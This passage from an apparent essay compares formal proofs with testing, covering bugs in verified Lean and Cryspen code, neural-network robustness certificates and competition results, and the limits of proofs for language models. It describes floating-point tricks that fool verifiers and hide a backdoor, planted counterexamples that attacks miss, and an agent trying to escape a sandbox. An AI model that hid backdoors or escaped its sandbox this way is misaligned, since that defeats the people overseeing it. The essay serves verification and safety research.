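The more serious bug in the lean-zip test was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit machine can't represent numbers of 2^64 or more, so for a very large n the sum wrapped round to about 23, and the program could write far more bytes than the runtime had reserved. According to kirancodes.me, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The missing check in the archive parser affected only lean-zip users, but this bug put at risk any Lean program that lets a stranger choose how many bytes it reads, whatever had been proved about the program.

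Translating code between programming languages can also introduce errors. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes five examples that exploit gaps in hax, a tool that translates Rust code into the language of the prover F*. Each example compiles, passes its functional tests and goes through hax without a warning, yet contains a security flaw. Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, constructed the examples, so they show what flaws could pass through hax but not how often this happens.

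A team can check its verification tools informally by testing them. It can give the verifier programs known to be wrong and see whether the verifier rejects them, run a second checker over the finished proof (Coq comes with one that is partly independent), and fuzz the runtime and the compiler.

### Wrong specifications

The lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* say that a specification can guarantee too little or too much. IronFleet's specification guaranteed too little because it didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. If the network duplicated a message in a banking application, for example, a payment could go through twice without contradicting the proof.

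Errors in the specification of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, show how small such mistakes can be. They concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key in a way that should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers below 3,329 to d bits. To "decompress" a rounded number y, a program computes 3329 × y / 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division by N is to add N/2 first and then discard the remainder, so the correct formula is

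⌊(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋.

As Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* explains, the specification added 1,664 instead. This is half of 3,329, rounded down, and it is the right number for compression, which divides by 3,329. Somebody had evidently used it for both. With d = 1, the specification turned 0 into 832, whereas the standard gives 0. (The post claims that the two disagree on every input, which is slightly too strong. At d = 11 both turn 0 into 0.)

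The specification of encryption contained another error. Programs multiply polynomials faster after converting them to a different representation, and they must convert the product back before adding it to ordinary polynomials. The specification omitted the conversion back. In both cases Cryspen's Rust code followed the standard. Both errors had been in the specification since August 2024.

Running the specification as a program and comparing its output with known correct answers would have exposed either mistake, and a single test on zero would have exposed the one in decompression.

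Security specifications are harder to test, because no set of example inputs can confirm that a secret stays secret. *Who Verifies the Verifiers?* (Oechsner, Pereira and Scholl, 2025) examines the reliability of the machine-checked proofs for a verified implementation of Line-Point Zero-Knowledge, a protocol in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A useful informal check for such a protocol is to have independent experts read the definition of security and then try to attack the implementation.

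### Proofs that nobody ran

Actually trying to prove the Rust code correct would also have exposed the errors in the ML-KEM specification. Symbolic Software writes that even completed proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. But the code followed the standard and the specification didn't, so a sound prover would have rejected any proof that the two matched, and somebody would have had to find out why.

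The errors survived because F* lets developers "admit" a module, so that the tool accepts its statements without checking the proofs. This lets people work on one part of a proof before another is finished. Symbolic Software reports that the module linking the encryption code to its specification was admitted, although Cryspen's status page listed it as fully verified.

Another error was in a lemma about a program that unpacks 12-bit numbers. These numbers range from 0 to 4,095, but the lemma claimed that each fits in a single bit. Almost any checking would have caught the error, but the module was on a list of slow modules whose proofs the build system accepted unchecked by default. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that turned on full checking. The status page listed "yes" for the module's correctness, while the file's header labelled its verification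 "lax".

A buyer can detect this failure without understanding the proof. She can run all the proofs on her own machine, with no step accepted without proof, and ask for a list of every remaining assumption. She can also put a bug into a copy of the code, as the team that verified Signal's protocol did. If the code still passes verification, the verifier isn't checking that part of it.

### The dispute over libcrux

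Kobeissi, whose company is Symbolic Software, has revised his paper *Verification Theatre* many times. The June 2026 version, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a mistake in the order of a number's bytes, caused real decryption failures in Signal. In another, a 32-bit counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the program would then reuse a number that must never repeat with the same key. Random tests would almost never reach that point, but a reviewer might notice the flaw, and a tester who started the counter near its limit would find it.

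The other four were in specification or proof code: the three errors in ML-KEM and a wrong description of multiplication in the proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The ML-DSA proofs relied on axioms about certain processor instructions. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) explains that the mistake made these axioms false and the proofs worthless. Comparing the axioms with the instructions' output on random numbers would probably have revealed the mistake.

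Cryspen's main reply, Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), came in February, after the first disclosures but before those about the specifications. Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs, one in an unverified wrapper and one in a fallback routine that he had written himself and that his test machines never used. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also pointed out that libcrux was a young library still in pre-release, that its repository stated which modules had proofs, and that verified libraries need manual review and testing as much as others do.

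Whether the later findings refute Bhargavan depends on what counts as verified code. The three ML-KEM errors didn't make the running program wrong, and it is fair to say that code whose proofs nobody ran was never verified. But if so, Cryspen was wrong to list those modules as verified on its status page, which customers had reason to rely on. Kobeissi's evidence on this point is strong because he names the files and settings, which anyone can look up. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before it enters the repository, which is hard to reconcile with a build that by default accepts the slow modules without checking their proofs.

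Cryspen has a better case on the nine bugs in unverified code, at least as evidence about proof. They show that a library can contain serious flaws alongside verified code, as Bhargavan had said himself, but not that any proof failed. Kobeissi's main complaint about them is that users couldn't easily tell which parts had proofs. He also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure, but he reports that the two projects differ greatly in how they document the boundary between verified and unverified code and in whether they run their proofs automatically.

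Both companies sell their expertise in this field, and the argument became personal. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who said Kobeissi's handling never seemed to be "in good faith or proportional". flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". The post also says that only 58.4% of the ML-KEM code in use has proofs that the tools actually check. If this second-hand figure is right, the label "formally verified" applied to little more than half of the code.

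### The record of unverified software

Judging how much the proofs achieved requires comparing these bugs with those in unverified software. The Csmith study allows the closest comparison, because it tested every compiler with the same tool. The table gives the bugs by compiler stage. CompCert also had a few crashes that Yang and colleagues don't assign to a stage.

| Stage | GCC | LLVM | CompCert |
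|---|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the program) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle end (optimises it) | 49 | 75 | 0 |
| Back end (produces instructions) | 17 | 74 | 2 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 | – |

The skill and care of CompCert's programmers alone can't explain why Csmith found no bugs in its middle end. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, which came from the same project, but none in GCC's front end. CompCert's smaller set of optimisations may have helped keep its middle end free of bugs.

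The table also shows roughly how many bugs a proof of one stage could have prevented. The middle end accounts for 74% of the bugs that developers traced to a stage in GCC and 47% in LLVM, so a complete proof of LLVM's middle end would have left more than half of these bugs in LLVM in place. The middle end's true shares are probably lower, because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to find bugs there.

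HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan also worked on, allows a similar comparison within one project. Firefox and Linux use code from it. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which their tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The library also contains 1,800 lines of unverified C. Bhargavan says that in nine years the team twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C.

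He doesn't say how many bugs, but "more commonly" implies at least three. Three would be one bug per 600 lines of unverified C, more than a hundred times the rate of one specification error per 67,500 lines of generated code. Part of the difference must come from the kind of code, since the unverified lines deal with the peculiarities of different machines, and some bugs appeared on machines that the team couldn't test. The figures also come from one of the developers, but the difference is still too large to dismiss easily.

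Bhargavan and two colleagues discovered KyberSlash, a vulnerability in many implementations of the method that became ML-KEM, according to Kudelski Security. Slides from the OpenSSL Conference say they found this flaw in code written by others while verifying their own Rust version. KyberSlash leaks secrets through the time a division takes. A proof that the results are correct wouldn't reveal such a leak, but the team was also running a formal, type-based check for operations whose timing could depend on a secret.

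Fonseca and colleagues compared their results with known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found that even mature ones had many protocol errors. For example, Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formally specified design, but the testing company Antithesis describes bugs in Raft implementations whose code has no proof. The comparison between verified and unverified systems isn't exact, because the unverified systems had many users to report bugs over many years and the verified prototypes had few. But Fonseca and colleagues searched the prototypes specifically for protocol errors and found none.

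Raw bug counts exaggerate the effect of CompCert's proof, because GCC is a much larger program and far more people use it and report its faults. This weakens Monniaux and Boulmé's statement that CompCert has had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

The lean-zip test had no unverified program for comparison. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, and the agent that ran the fuzzers, which did not know the code was verified, credited Lean's type system. A fairer test would run the same fuzzers on a compression program written in Lean without proofs and check for wrong output as well as memory faults.

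Someone who depends on a whole system may get less from a proof than these comparisons suggest. A mature server without a proof probably has more protocol errors than Verdi, but such errors often appear only when messages arrive in a rare order, and years of ordinary use may not reveal them. If the mature server crashed whenever a request arrived in pieces, users would soon have noticed and the developers would have fixed it. For an owner choosing which of the two to run next month, the mature server may well be safer, even though Verdi's protocol has a proof.

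## Proofs about trained neural networks, compared with attacks and sampling

The developers of Verdi, CompCert and lean-zip could say what each part of their program was supposed to do, but nobody can do this for a trained neural network. A network is a long series of simple calculations that use constants called weights. During training, a program keeps adjusting the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are mostly right. The software that carries out the calculations is ordinary code, which people can verify. But nobody chose the individual weights, and nobody has a formal definition of, say, "a picture of a cat" to use as a specification.

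Researchers therefore pick particular properties that they can state exactly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe many examples in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A network that estimates the number of records a database query will return should give a larger output for a larger input. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has ten properties about the advice the networks give in specified situations. Much of the research concerns robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the answer.

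### A certificate worked by hand

An attacker can often change a picture so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the network gives it a different label. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network gives the same label to every input within a given distance of one particular picture. Distance usually means the largest change to any single number in the input. If a picture's colour values run from 0 to 255, a distance of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 8.

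A network with two inputs and three neurons is enough to show how such proofs work:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- lead = h₂ − h₁ − 0.4

The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The lead is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, so the network is right whenever the lead is positive. For the input (0.6, 0.5), h₁ is 0.1, h₂ is 1.1 and the lead is 0.6. Suppose an attacker can change each number in the input by up to 0.2.

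Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range and pushes the ranges through the network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer. Applying the weights to the old centre gives the new centre, and applying their absolute values to the old radius gives the new radius. For x₁ − x₂ the centre is 0.1 and the radius is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the range is −0.3 to 0.5, and after ReLU h₁ lies between 0 and 0.5. For x₁ + x₂ the range is 0.7 to 1.5, which ReLU does not change. The lead is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2.

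A negative bound is inconclusive. It doesn't show that the network can fail, because the calculation combined the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁, and no single input produces both. The smallest h₂ occurs only when x₁ is low, and the largest h₁ only when x₁ is high. Interval bounds are calculated as if the two neurons varied independently, even though they share their inputs.

Linear bounds keep that connection. Over the range −0.3 to 0.5, ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−0.3, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.625 × (x₁ − x₂) + 0.1875. Putting this line in place of h₁ gives

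lead ≥ 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.5875.

The right-hand side has its minimum, 0.05, when the inputs are at their lowest values, 0.4 and 0.3, so the network is robust at this distance.

At a distance of 0.25, the same method gives −0.10 and fails. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem where the ReLU bends. If x₁ is below x₂, h₁ is zero and the lead is x₁ + x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is at least x₂, the lead is 2x₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.1. The lead is positive in both cases, so the certificate holds.

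| Method | Bound on the lead at distance 0.2 | Bound at distance 0.25 | Proves robustness up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.15 |
| Linear bounds | 0.05 | −0.10 | about 0.22 |
| Linear bounds with one split | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Beyond 0.30 no proof is possible, because the attacker can reach an input with a negative lead. A verifier that can keep splitting will eventually reach an answer for any network of this kind, but each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so fifty such neurons could produce about 10^15 cases. Practical tools split only where the bounds are too loose.

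An attack gives an upper bound on the smallest lead. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, repeatedly moves the input in whichever direction lowers the lead fastest, while staying within the permitted region. At distance 0.25 it would find an input with a lead of 0.1. Together with the linear bound, this puts the smallest lead between −0.1 and 0.1. We can't tell from the attack alone whether 0.1 is the minimum, or from the linear bound alone how much of the shortfall comes from the bound's looseness.

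### What the verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for correctly proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 cases in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, settling 94% of the cases. It had also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that two researchers built in two months by having the AI coding tool Claude Code write it.

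The 94% doesn't predict success on a network from outside the competition, because the competitors vote on which benchmarks enter the main track and can tune their tools. On a benchmark that deliberately included hard cases, the best tool settled only 38 of 60.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let the attacker change one pixel and others all 150,528 input values. Smaller networks can be harder to verify. The competition also included two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models but were cut down to fewer than 80,000 weights each, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of their 200 properties. Part of the reason for the lower success rate is that the designers had removed the easy cases. Transformers also multiply computed quantities together and use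 more complicated functions than ReLU, and straight lines fit these operations less well.

Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard tools must keep the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one graphics processor. They adapt techniques used to train large models to spread the work over several processors.

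Verification of small networks has become much faster. Verifying a single ACAS Xu property originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

### What a proof adds after an attack

The competition's results give a rough estimate of how often a network that survives an attack lasting a few minutes is actually safe. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without splitting, so its counterexamples show what a simple attack finds. The table compares these counterexamples with the results of the best verifier on each benchmark.

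| Benchmark | Cases | Refuted by the simple attack | Survived the attack | Survivors proved safe | Survivors refuted by a verifier | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 662 | 418 | 418 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 200 | 33 | 167 | 127 | 0 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 200 | 35 | 165 | 139 | 4 | 22 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 186 | 38 | 148 | 139 | 9 | 0 |
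| SoundnessBench (planted faults) | 60 | 0 | 60 | 14 | 45 | 1 |

The first row shows that the no-method baseline can be weak, since 61% of the stated properties were false even though the safeNLP networks had been given training meant to make them robust. The simple attack found all the false properties, so someone who ran only the attack would have reached the right conclusion in all 1,080 cases. The proofs added certainty about the other 418 properties, which there was already good reason to believe.

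On the ACAS Xu networks, 6% of the properties that survived the attack were false, which is a high rate for a system that advises aircraft. The verifiers settled every one of the surviving properties. On the image networks, they left 40 cases undecided in one benchmark and 22 in the other. They confirmed most of the survivors there and refuted few or none, so a timeout on these networks is weak evidence of a fault.

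SoundnessBench is different because its networks were built to have counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. The simple attack found none of them, and at least three quarters of the properties for which it found no counterexample were false. An attack therefore gives good assurance about a network produced by ordinary training, but very little about one that a hostile supplier may have built. The filter with four special bytes had the same problem, but here reading the weights doesn't reveal the planted counterexamples.

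The comparison is limited because SuperSimple's attack is only a baseline, and a determined tester would have found more counterexamples. The designers of several benchmarks also removed cases that were easy to prove, so an unfiltered set would have a higher share of safe cases among those where the attack found no counterexample.

### Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the stated distance alters the label. For the competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods intended to make such proofs possible, and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the undecided images, for which the tool found neither a proof nor a counterexample, to the certified ones. This total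 is the highest that the network's true robust accuracy could be.

| Dataset and distance | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
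| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

An undecided image is either safe without a proof or unsafe without a known attack, and the figures don't show which. The two CIFAR-10 networks therefore can't be ranked at a distance of 2/255. The standard one is ahead on certified accuracy, but the wide one is ahead if only images with a known counterexample count as failures. At 8/255 the uncertainty nearly disappears, and the standard network's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.5% and 36.8%.

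The larger gap is between networks trained for proof and networks trained only to resist attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 74% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks. That is twice the certified accuracy of Kaulen's networks at the same distance. These are different networks, and the upper limits for the certified ones show that they are less robust, so loose proofs don't explain the gap. Training for proof favors networks with tight bounds, usually interval bounds, and this restricts what they can learn. At 8/255 the certified networks mislabel more than 40% of unaltered images.

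For most purposes, the attack-tested network gives more assurance than the certified one that the next image will get the right label. Nobody can prove most of its 74%, and a better attack might reduce that figure, but a new attack would have to break half of the images that survive today before the certified network became the safer choice. The certificate is better for a user who needs to know about one particular image, because it settles that case whatever attacks people invent later.

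A certificate shows that the network gives the same label to every image within a certified distance of one particular image. The label can still be wrong, so a network that mistakes a lorry for a ship can be certified for that image. The figure of 66% is an average over a sample of test images, so applying it to next year's images requires assuming, as with any other test, that they resemble the sample. An operator can avoid this assumption by computing a certificate for each image as it arrives. If an attacker has altered that image by no more than the certified distance, the original would have received the same label.

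### When "proved" is wrong

The hand proofs used exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 1. So the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the processor and the software.

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that floating-point errors can make verifiers give false guarantees. They could also make CROWN, a predecessor of the tool that won the competition, return wrong results by choosing a network's design and weights. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues used rounding errors to hide a backdoor that an exact verifier missed. In both cases, the verifier's mathematics was correct for a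 network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded numbers.

Rounding errors probably pose little danger in an ordinary network. If a verifier proves a lead of at least 0.05, errors of about a millionth won't overturn it. The danger is serious when the network's supplier wants the proof to be wrong, because they can use enormous weights to magnify a rounding error. Attacks also give the least assurance when the supplier is hostile.

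Jia and Rinard proposed two remedies. A verifier can model the rounding in both its own calculations and the deployed network's, or developers can use networks whose weights and calculations are whole numbers. The first is hard because, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out, the precision and the order of operations both affect the result, so a proof that allows for rounding on one machine may not hold on another. Some tools and methods now account for part of this. PyRAT, third in the 2026 competition, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) develops certificates for networks that run with rounding.

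The competition's organisers also had to deal with this problem. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, with both counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can disprove another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original conditions exactly on a fixed version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because that software also rounds numbers.

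Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN gave one, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and Vibecheck, the AI-written tool, gave none. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, but only a false proof would mislead someone who relied on a certificate.

A false proof can also go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed the cases in which PGD found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. A tool that returned "proved" every time would have had the same score as ACT. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved only 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127, so its result on the harder transformers is somewhat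 suspect, although no tool refuted any of the 200.

A machine-checked proof would resolve the doubt. The tools in the competition report a verdict, and the rules don't require a proof that a separate checker could examine. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Until then, a claim that a network's property is "proved" relies on a much larger trusted base than the same claim about the C code of seL4. A buyer can still use a second verifier and planted faults, the same informal checks used for other verification tools.

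### Proofs built from an explanation

Bounds that ignore how a network works tend to become looser with every layer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to get tighter bounds by starting from an explanation of how the network works. They used the results of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute, to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that had learned to output the largest of K numbers.

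The baseline proof is brute force, which establishes the network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input and counting the correct answers. If each input contains K numbers, with 64 possible values for each, then K = 4 requires 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. K = 10 requires about 10^18. At the opposite extreme, the claim that accuracy is at least zero needs no calculation but is uninformative.

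An explanation of how the network works allows a proof between these two. For example, the network's attention step might give more weight to larger numbers, and a later step might copy whichever number received the most weight. For each possible largest number, a proof can then check only the hardest combinations of other numbers and infer that the network also handles the easier ones. If only three of the four numbers mattered in this way, there would be about 260,000 cases instead of 17 million. But when a proof groups inputs together, it has to assume the network does as badly on all of them as on the worst one, so a shorter proof usually gives a weaker bound.

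*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can use proofs to grade an explanation of a network. They write a verifier program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. A faithful explanation allows a short proof with a bound close to the real accuracy, while a wrong one gives a poor bound. This may be the best use of the method so far, because it gives a numerical measure of claims that researchers otherwise judge by eye.

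The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The real weights never match the explanation exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a proof could use. If 10,000 such differences each add or subtract 0.01 at random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But unless a proof includes a check that they cancel, it can only show that the total is at most 100.

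*BlockCert* (2025) shows how errors grow in a deeper network. It replaces each block of a transformer with a simpler version and uses a theorem, checked in Lean, to bound the difference in the final output. The bound is the sum of the blocks' errors, each multiplied by the most that every later block can magnify a difference. With 12 blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, the bound is 0.12 if no block magnifies differences and about 41 if each block can double them. The Lean proof covers only how the errors combine. For real models, the size of each block's error comes from measurements on sample inputs, and *BlockCert* explicitly disclaims a guarantee for all inputs.

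For the owner of a network, compact proofs are so far a poor substitute for sampling. Both measure average accuracy on a known set of inputs, the kind of claim that sampling handles best. Testing ten thousand random inputs without finding an error would put a low upper limit on the failure rate, and this takes no understanding of the network. A proof that accuracy is at least 90% would be certain but less informative. It would also lack a proof's usual advantage against an adversary, who could pick inputs from the remaining 10%. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a toy task and that their proofs didn't produce qualitatively new insights.

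### Estimates that compete with sampling

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case reasoning with typical-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has pursued a similar idea. It looks for methods that calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running the network on samples or claiming to prove the answer.

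Suppose the three-neuron network's inputs, x₁ and x₂, independently follow bell curves with means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 each. Then x₁ − x₂ also follows a bell curve, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.14, and a standard formula gives the average of h₁ as 0.12. The average of h₂ is 1.1, so the average lead is 1.1 − 0.12 − 0.4 = 0.58. Estimating the average lead by sampling, with a standard error of 0.001, would take about 33,000 runs.

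The method resembles interval bound propagation, except that it passes on averages and spreads instead of ranges. In deeper networks the values no longer follow exact bell curves, so cumulant propagation also tracks further numbers, called cumulants, that describe the shape of a distribution. Any version that is practical to compute has to leave some of them out without proving that they are negligible. A proof can't rely on its assumption that errors without structure cancel.

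An estimate without a guarantee is trustworthy only if it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that cumulant propagation achieves this for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. It also repeats a conjecture by Neyman and colleagues (2025) that a method of this kind can match any other estimation procedure if it has the record of how training selected the weights. If the conjecture is true, such a method could estimate how often one chess program beats another without playing any games.

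Random weights are the favourable case, though, because training gives weights structure, and a method that assumes no structure could then be badly wrong. The conjecture's condition about the training record reflects this limitation. Nobody has yet shown a comparable advantage for a large trained model.

Safety researchers are interested mainly because of rare outputs. If a model does something terrible once in a billion inputs, a million samples will almost certainly miss it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two alternatives to plain sampling on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that tend to produce the rare output, samples them more often, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to values too rare to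 observe. Both did better than plain sampling, and the better of the two was importance sampling, which is closer to an attack than to a calculation from the weights.

An owner could check any of these estimates against sampling when the output is common enough to observe. For rarer outputs, she would have to trust the method without being able to test it. Rare outputs are also more likely to come from some unusual structure in the weights, such as a backdoor, which would be hardest for the method to handle. For now, she might use these estimates to decide what to investigate, but a low estimate shouldn't reassure her much.

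### How far this is from a language model

The sandbox's owner would most like a proof that her agent never tries to get out. Computing power is one obstacle, because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens, and agents read thousands of tokens at a time.

Published proofs about language models cover small parts of old models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention in single layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, for 480 queries drawn from five sample inputs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a model to read its internal features. An auditor might block a request because the active features concern growing a pathogen, but they show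 that a small change of wording can make the features suggest workplace culture instead.

For each layer of GPT-2, attacks found a large mismatch between the substitute and the original, and a verifier proved an upper limit on the mismatch within a given region. The true worst case lies between these two values, as it did for the three-neuron network. Both values rose in later layers, so looseness in the proof can't fully explain the rise in the proved limit. Retraining one substitute to make it easier to verify cut the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20 when the text was reworded.

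These proofs also depend on samples. Verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer around the values that a sample of reworded inputs produced. A rewording outside the sample might produce values outside the region, where the theorem doesn't apply. More computing power might eventually fix that. But they also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. A proof of robustness to synonyms would fail in those cases even with more computing power, because the property is false.

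The other obstacle is the specification. safeNLP comes closer than most benchmarks to something users want. One of its two networks recognises when a person asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. Each sentence is represented as a point in a 30-dimensional space, and each property covers a box in that space containing the points for one sentence and its rewordings. The proof shows that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

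But a separate language model turns sentences into those numbers, and nobody has proved anything about that model. A new rewording may fall outside the box. Most points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. Even when the classifier recognises the question correctly, the chatbot still has to answer it honestly, and nobody has a formal definition of an honest answer.

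Attacks and sampling currently give more assurance than any proof about the network for claims such as whether a chatbot will admit to being a machine. A red-teamer who asks the finished chatbot a thousand times can't cover every wording, but she tests the encoder, the classifier and the answer together, and she can recognise a lie without defining one. Adding the safeNLP proofs to her tests would remove some doubt about one small component, but would not help an owner find out whether her agent will try to leave the sandbox.

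## From a proved property to the safety of an AI system

A theorem about a network, or about the software around it, settles a question about one part of a system. To conclude from it that the system will not cause harm, people need further premises:

- the machine in use runs the program that the theorem describes, and runs it correctly;
- the rest of the system and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes;
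- in those surroundings, the property excludes everything that counts as harm.

The conclusion follows logically from these premises, but only observation and judgement can support the premises. People have argued since the 1980s about how much this reduces the value of a proof.

### Fetzer's argument

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the word "program" has two meanings. It can mean an abstract structure, like an algorithm, which people can prove things about by logic alone. It can also mean something that causes a physical machine to act. A proof about the machine is conditional because it depends on premises such as "this chip adds correctly", which people learn from experience and which may be false. Fetzer concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform.

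Fetzer's article angered people in the field, and ten researchers wrote to the journal in 1989 to complain that it attacked a claim verifiers didn't make. The logician Jon Barwise saw the dispute as an example of a common mistake in applied mathematics, confusing a model with the thing it models. Avra Cohn, who had worked on proofs about a British microprocessor called Viper, made a point similar to Fetzer's. A proof can show that two descriptions of a chip agree, but it can't be about the physical chip or what the designer intended. A company that had licensed Viper technology sued the British defence ministry over claims about how fully the design had been proved, but the company went into liquidation before a court could hear the case.

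Fetzer was right that a proof can't make anyone certain about a machine. This barely weakens the case for proof in the three comparisons, since an owner who runs no checks also relies on the chip adding correctly. Tests of the finished machine have the advantage of exercising the real chip and compiler, but their results also hold next week only if the chip keeps working as it did. Fetzer's argument is therefore a good reason to keep such tests when adding a proof, but gives little reason to skip the proof.

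### A world model, a specification and a verifier

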